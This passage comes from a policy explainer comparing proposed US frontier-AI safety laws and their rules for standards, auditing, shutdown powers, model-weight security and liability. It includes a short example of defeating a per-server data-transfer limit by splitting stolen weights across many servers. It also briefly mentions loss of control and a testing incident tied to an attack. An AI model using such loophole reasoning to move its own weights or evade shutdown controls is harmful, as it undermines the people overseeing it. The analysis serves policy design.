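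The bill requires developers to have their models tested but doesn't set a standard the models must meet. If the virus company gave the department everything it asked for, and the department found that the model helped novices grow viruses, the company would still be complying with the bill and could release the model. The sponsors wanted to gather evidence before setting rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. A later Congress would then decide what counts as safe enough.

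LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows that the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and it listed no further action as of June 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire at the end of this Congress unless it passes.

A newer bill, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026).

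### A regulator that writes the minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to write the standard and check it. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal regulator sets minimum standards, and every covered developer must publish a framework that meets them. The standards cover five subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
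- offensive hacking
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

The plan would cover any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test, so it would also cover a laboratory that spent billions on training but sold nothing.

This plan would make an adequacy assessment much simpler. An IVO applying the FRONTIER Act's test has to weigh a model's total benefits against the chance of catastrophe. ARI's examiners would instead compare the framework with a published federal minimum. If that minimum required a pathogen filter on every product, they could fail the virus company without estimating the chance of a pandemic. The regulator would still have to make the hard judgment, but only once, in public, when it wrote the standard.

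Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough good private verifiers emerged for a given risk, each developer would choose one, and the government would examine the developer too. In a final phase, the government could assign a second private verifier in place of its own examiners. A marked difference between the two results would prompt a review. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the verifiers, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. The government would do the adequacy assessment itself in every phase.

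The regulator would update the standards regularly but couldn't reduce the margin of safety. If Anthropic's original three-month testing interval had been a federal standard, the regulator could have relaxed it only if it found that fewer, better tests left the public no less safe. That would be hard to show when nobody can measure the margin precisely, so some outdated rules might stay in force.

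ARI also proposes that when a developer and its examiners dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until they settle it. The virus company would then have a strong reason to install its filter quickly. But a mistaken examiner could hold up a safe model, and ARI doesn't set a deadline for resolving disputes.

ARI does set a deadline for emergencies. An order to stop a model would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act for up to 45 days with little court review, while Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). ARI's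 version would let the government act quickly and give the company an early hearing. But the court might have little evidence, since outside investigators couldn't answer every question about the Hugging Face attack even after six days at OpenAI.

Many advocacy groups support ARI's main demand. In a letter of 16 September 2026, ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

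### Off switches and the newest House draft

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would set only one standard, that a company must be able to shut its system down. The bill, from Rep. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would have the Department of Homeland Security write the rules within 90 days of enactment, Broadband Breakfast reports. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

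Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover a similar accident. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, which rules out unreleased models, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, where this attack began.

The revenue threshold could also exclude the newest models. The bill covers a company that offers a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A model released this month earned nothing last year, so the bill might not apply to it when it is least familiar. The department could avoid this by treating a product such as ChatGPT as one system that gets new models over time.

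The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before then. He is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", which would let states go further than the federal rules.

Three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, announced a broader plan, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would still have safety frameworks, but under federal requirements and with outside checks. The government could fine violators and stop a dangerous model in an emergency. The announcement doesn't specify whether federal officials could set a company's risk thresholds, so it's unclear how much choice the company would keep.

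By 4 December the sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues rank the draft and the MONITOR Act as the strongest and most comprehensive legislation so far. Those two bills and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

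California may use that freedom. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing both during training and after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who had helped develop the idea of competing private regulators, was one of the experts who advised on them. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January, but they show how quickly opinion has moved. A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 had found little support for shutdown requirements after California's SB 1047 failed.

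| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company proposes, and the AI Office can object | AI Office and experts it appoints | The Commission, within the EU | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A later Congress, using test results | Energy Department | No one on the basis of test results alone | In a Senate committee at last record |
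| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | The same regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| ARI's plan | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers | Senior officials, subject to a court within days | Advocacy group's proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, for shutdown ability only | Homeland Security, through incident reports | Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
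| SAFE AI Act | Federal requirements, details open | Commerce regulator and outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency | Discussion draft |

The Trump administration has continued with its voluntary accord instead. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Designs in between

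A law can let a company write its own framework but set the minimum it must do once a model becomes dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal is based on biosafety rules, which are much stricter for a laboratory that works with Ebola than for one that works with harmless bacteria. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard and were strong enough to stop theft and misuse.

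The comparison with biosafety is imperfect because scientists know how dangerous Ebola is, and that changes little from year to year. A model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or trains it further, so its hazard level would need frequent review. The proposal would give agencies six months to publish the levels, which may be enough for computer security but is optimistic for loss of control.

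Another compromise lets the industry draft standards and an agency approve them. The United States regulates the reliability of its electricity grid this way. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a nonprofit, writes the standards with the industry's help. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or demand one on a new subject, but can't write its own version. Power companies can face fines for breaking an approved standard.

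For AI, this arrangement would use the developers' knowledge without letting each one choose its own rule. But it is slow. After a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in August 2003, Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007. Four years would be far too long to wait for tests of new AI abilities.

In a third design, an agency approves each company's framework before it takes effect. The virus company could propose moving its threshold from 60% to 95%, but the old threshold would apply until the agency agreed. This needn't delay every release, because a company could launch any number of models under an approved framework. The law could also let companies tighten a framework without waiting for approval. There are about five very large developers, so an agency could read each proposal closely. The agency would still need a minimum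 standard, because otherwise approval might depend on which official read the proposal.

### What an auditor could check if the law required secure weights

Security is much easier to audit when someone else has set a definite rule. The July bill requires a developer to explain how it protects its model weights, but lets the developer decide which thieves it wants to stop. Suppose the virus company promises in its framework "security appropriate to the threats we face". An auditor could confirm that the company had locks, passwords and a security team, and that its managers considered these appropriate, but couldn't find a violation unless the security was plainly careless.

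In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, described five levels of security for model weights. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fifth should stop the most determined operations of the best-equipped governments. Suppose a regulator required the third level for every frontier model and turned that requirement into four specific rules, because nobody can directly check whether a company would stop a gang.

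| Invented federal rule | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| The company lists every copy of the weights | Search its storage systems for copies missing from the list |
| Two authorized employees must approve any copy | Ask one employee to try it alone |
| No server may send out more than 1% of the weights' size in a day | Read the network logs and try to send a large test file |
| An outside team spends eight weeks a year trying to steal a dummy file | Read the team's report and check that the company fixed what it found |

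An auditor could settle most of these points in a few weeks. The rules would also stop a company from lowering its own requirement shortly before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Under a federal rule that covered sophisticated insiders, Anthropic would have had to comply or persuade the regulator to change the rule.

A company could still follow all four rules and have its weights stolen. Under the 1% limit, a thief who controls one server needs 100 days to copy the model, but one who controls 50 could take a different piece from each and finish in two days. Somebody would have to notice this gap before the regulator could close it with an alarm or a limit on the total across all servers. That is a reason to keep an adequacy assessment even after the government has set a standard.

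Which models a rule covers matters as much as what it requires. If the stronger security applied only to models that exceeded the company's own virology threshold, the company could avoid it by setting that threshold at 95%. The example prevents this by covering every frontier model, which makes sense for security because any large developer has weights worth stealing.

A requirement to secure model weights may also be the easiest of these standards to enact. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suspects that the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies, and notes that nobody in Congress wants that. He thinks the most popular measures could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, where overriding a veto takes 67.

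### Does the government know enough?

Critics of government standards doubt that officials could write or check them well. AI companies pay more than the government does, and they know their own models better. In meat inspection, the law demanded more expertise than the agency had, and inspectors couldn't judge the plans they inspected.

ARI would hire examiners under the special pay rules of a national laboratory, and expects the number of examinations to be a bigger problem than the examiners' skill. That seems plausible for a handful of developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff for this work. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has classified intelligence no company can match. That intelligence would help an agency decide which foreign thieves a developer must be able to stop.

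The government would still need its own experts under private verification, because judging an IVO's methods before licensing it takes much the same knowledge as examining a developer. The shortage of experts is a better argument for funding an agency than for letting companies set their own standards.

### Can a rule keep up?

Another objection is that the science is too young to write into law, as Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued against OpenAI's blueprint. If a bad test became a federal rule, it could do real damage because companies would train their staff and design their products to pass it.

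ARI would revise its standards on a fixed cycle and end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal would test models for almost a year before recommending any permanent standard, and dangerous models could go on sale in the meantime. Their bill also sets a computing threshold that is likely to become outdated. The Energy Secretary couldn't change it without a joint resolution of Congress, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with far less computing.

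Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who argues that testing before release is important but that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterward. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports. Without them, the department would learn from tests in its own laboratory how a model failed, but might miss how customers got past the model's safeguards.

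The objection is much weaker for security than for behavior. Companies have protected valuable files for decades, and an auditor can test whether one employee acting alone can copy the weights. A regulator could set firm rules for security now and, for newer risks, begin by requiring companies to run tests and report the results.

### Who would influence the regulator?

Companies could still shape a standard that the government writes, because they have the data, employ many of the experts, and lobby. Anthropic has already given Congress a draft bill. According to Biometric Update, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

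Under ARI's plan, the regulator would draw on what developers already promise and do, so if all five large companies had weak filters, a weak filter might look like the best anyone could manage. ARI replies that the regulator must use its own judgment instead of averaging industry practice, and that a developer with a better safeguard could lead the government to raise the minimum for everyone. A company with a cheap, effective filter might therefore reveal it to make rivals spend money catching up, while one with an expensive filter might keep quiet to avoid being required to keep using it.

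Industry influence doesn't always weaken the rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, published by Common Dreams, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models. Critics quoted in the article want more, and Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that exceeds human control. Still, a company can sincerely want regulation and prefer rules that suit its own products. If a regulator published the evidence for each standard, rules that favor particular companies would be easier to spot. Companies would influence a regulator's standards too, but they can write their own without anyone else's agreement.

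### Delay and false comfort

Waiting for approval can hurt people who would have benefited from the model. For the earlier invented model with $50 billion in benefits over ten years, a 60-day review would cost about $820 million if it meant losing 60 days of those benefits. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of $130 billion, so reviews would pay for themselves if they caught and fixed one such model in about every 160 reviewed. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower.

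Model releases in the United States already face delays without clear rules, as models from Anthropic and OpenAI did in June. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized the government for improvising a restriction on a model under laws not designed for AI and without due process for the company. For a developer deciding when to launch, a 60-day review with published criteria could be better than a phone call from the White House, but it would be slower than the absence of review that developers would otherwise have when the government intervenes less.

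Approval could also make a model seem safer than it is. A hospital might skip its own checks because the government had approved the model, and a company might tell a jury that officials had approved its safeguards. ARI would not let a company gain immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability by passing an examination.

Congress would have to state clearly in the law whether federal approval of an AI model blocks state-law claims against its developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims against its maker, because the medical device law has a clause overriding state requirements that differ from federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug whose label the agency had approved, under a drug law that had no such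 clause. If Congress based an AI law on the device law, families harmed by an approved model could lose their claims.
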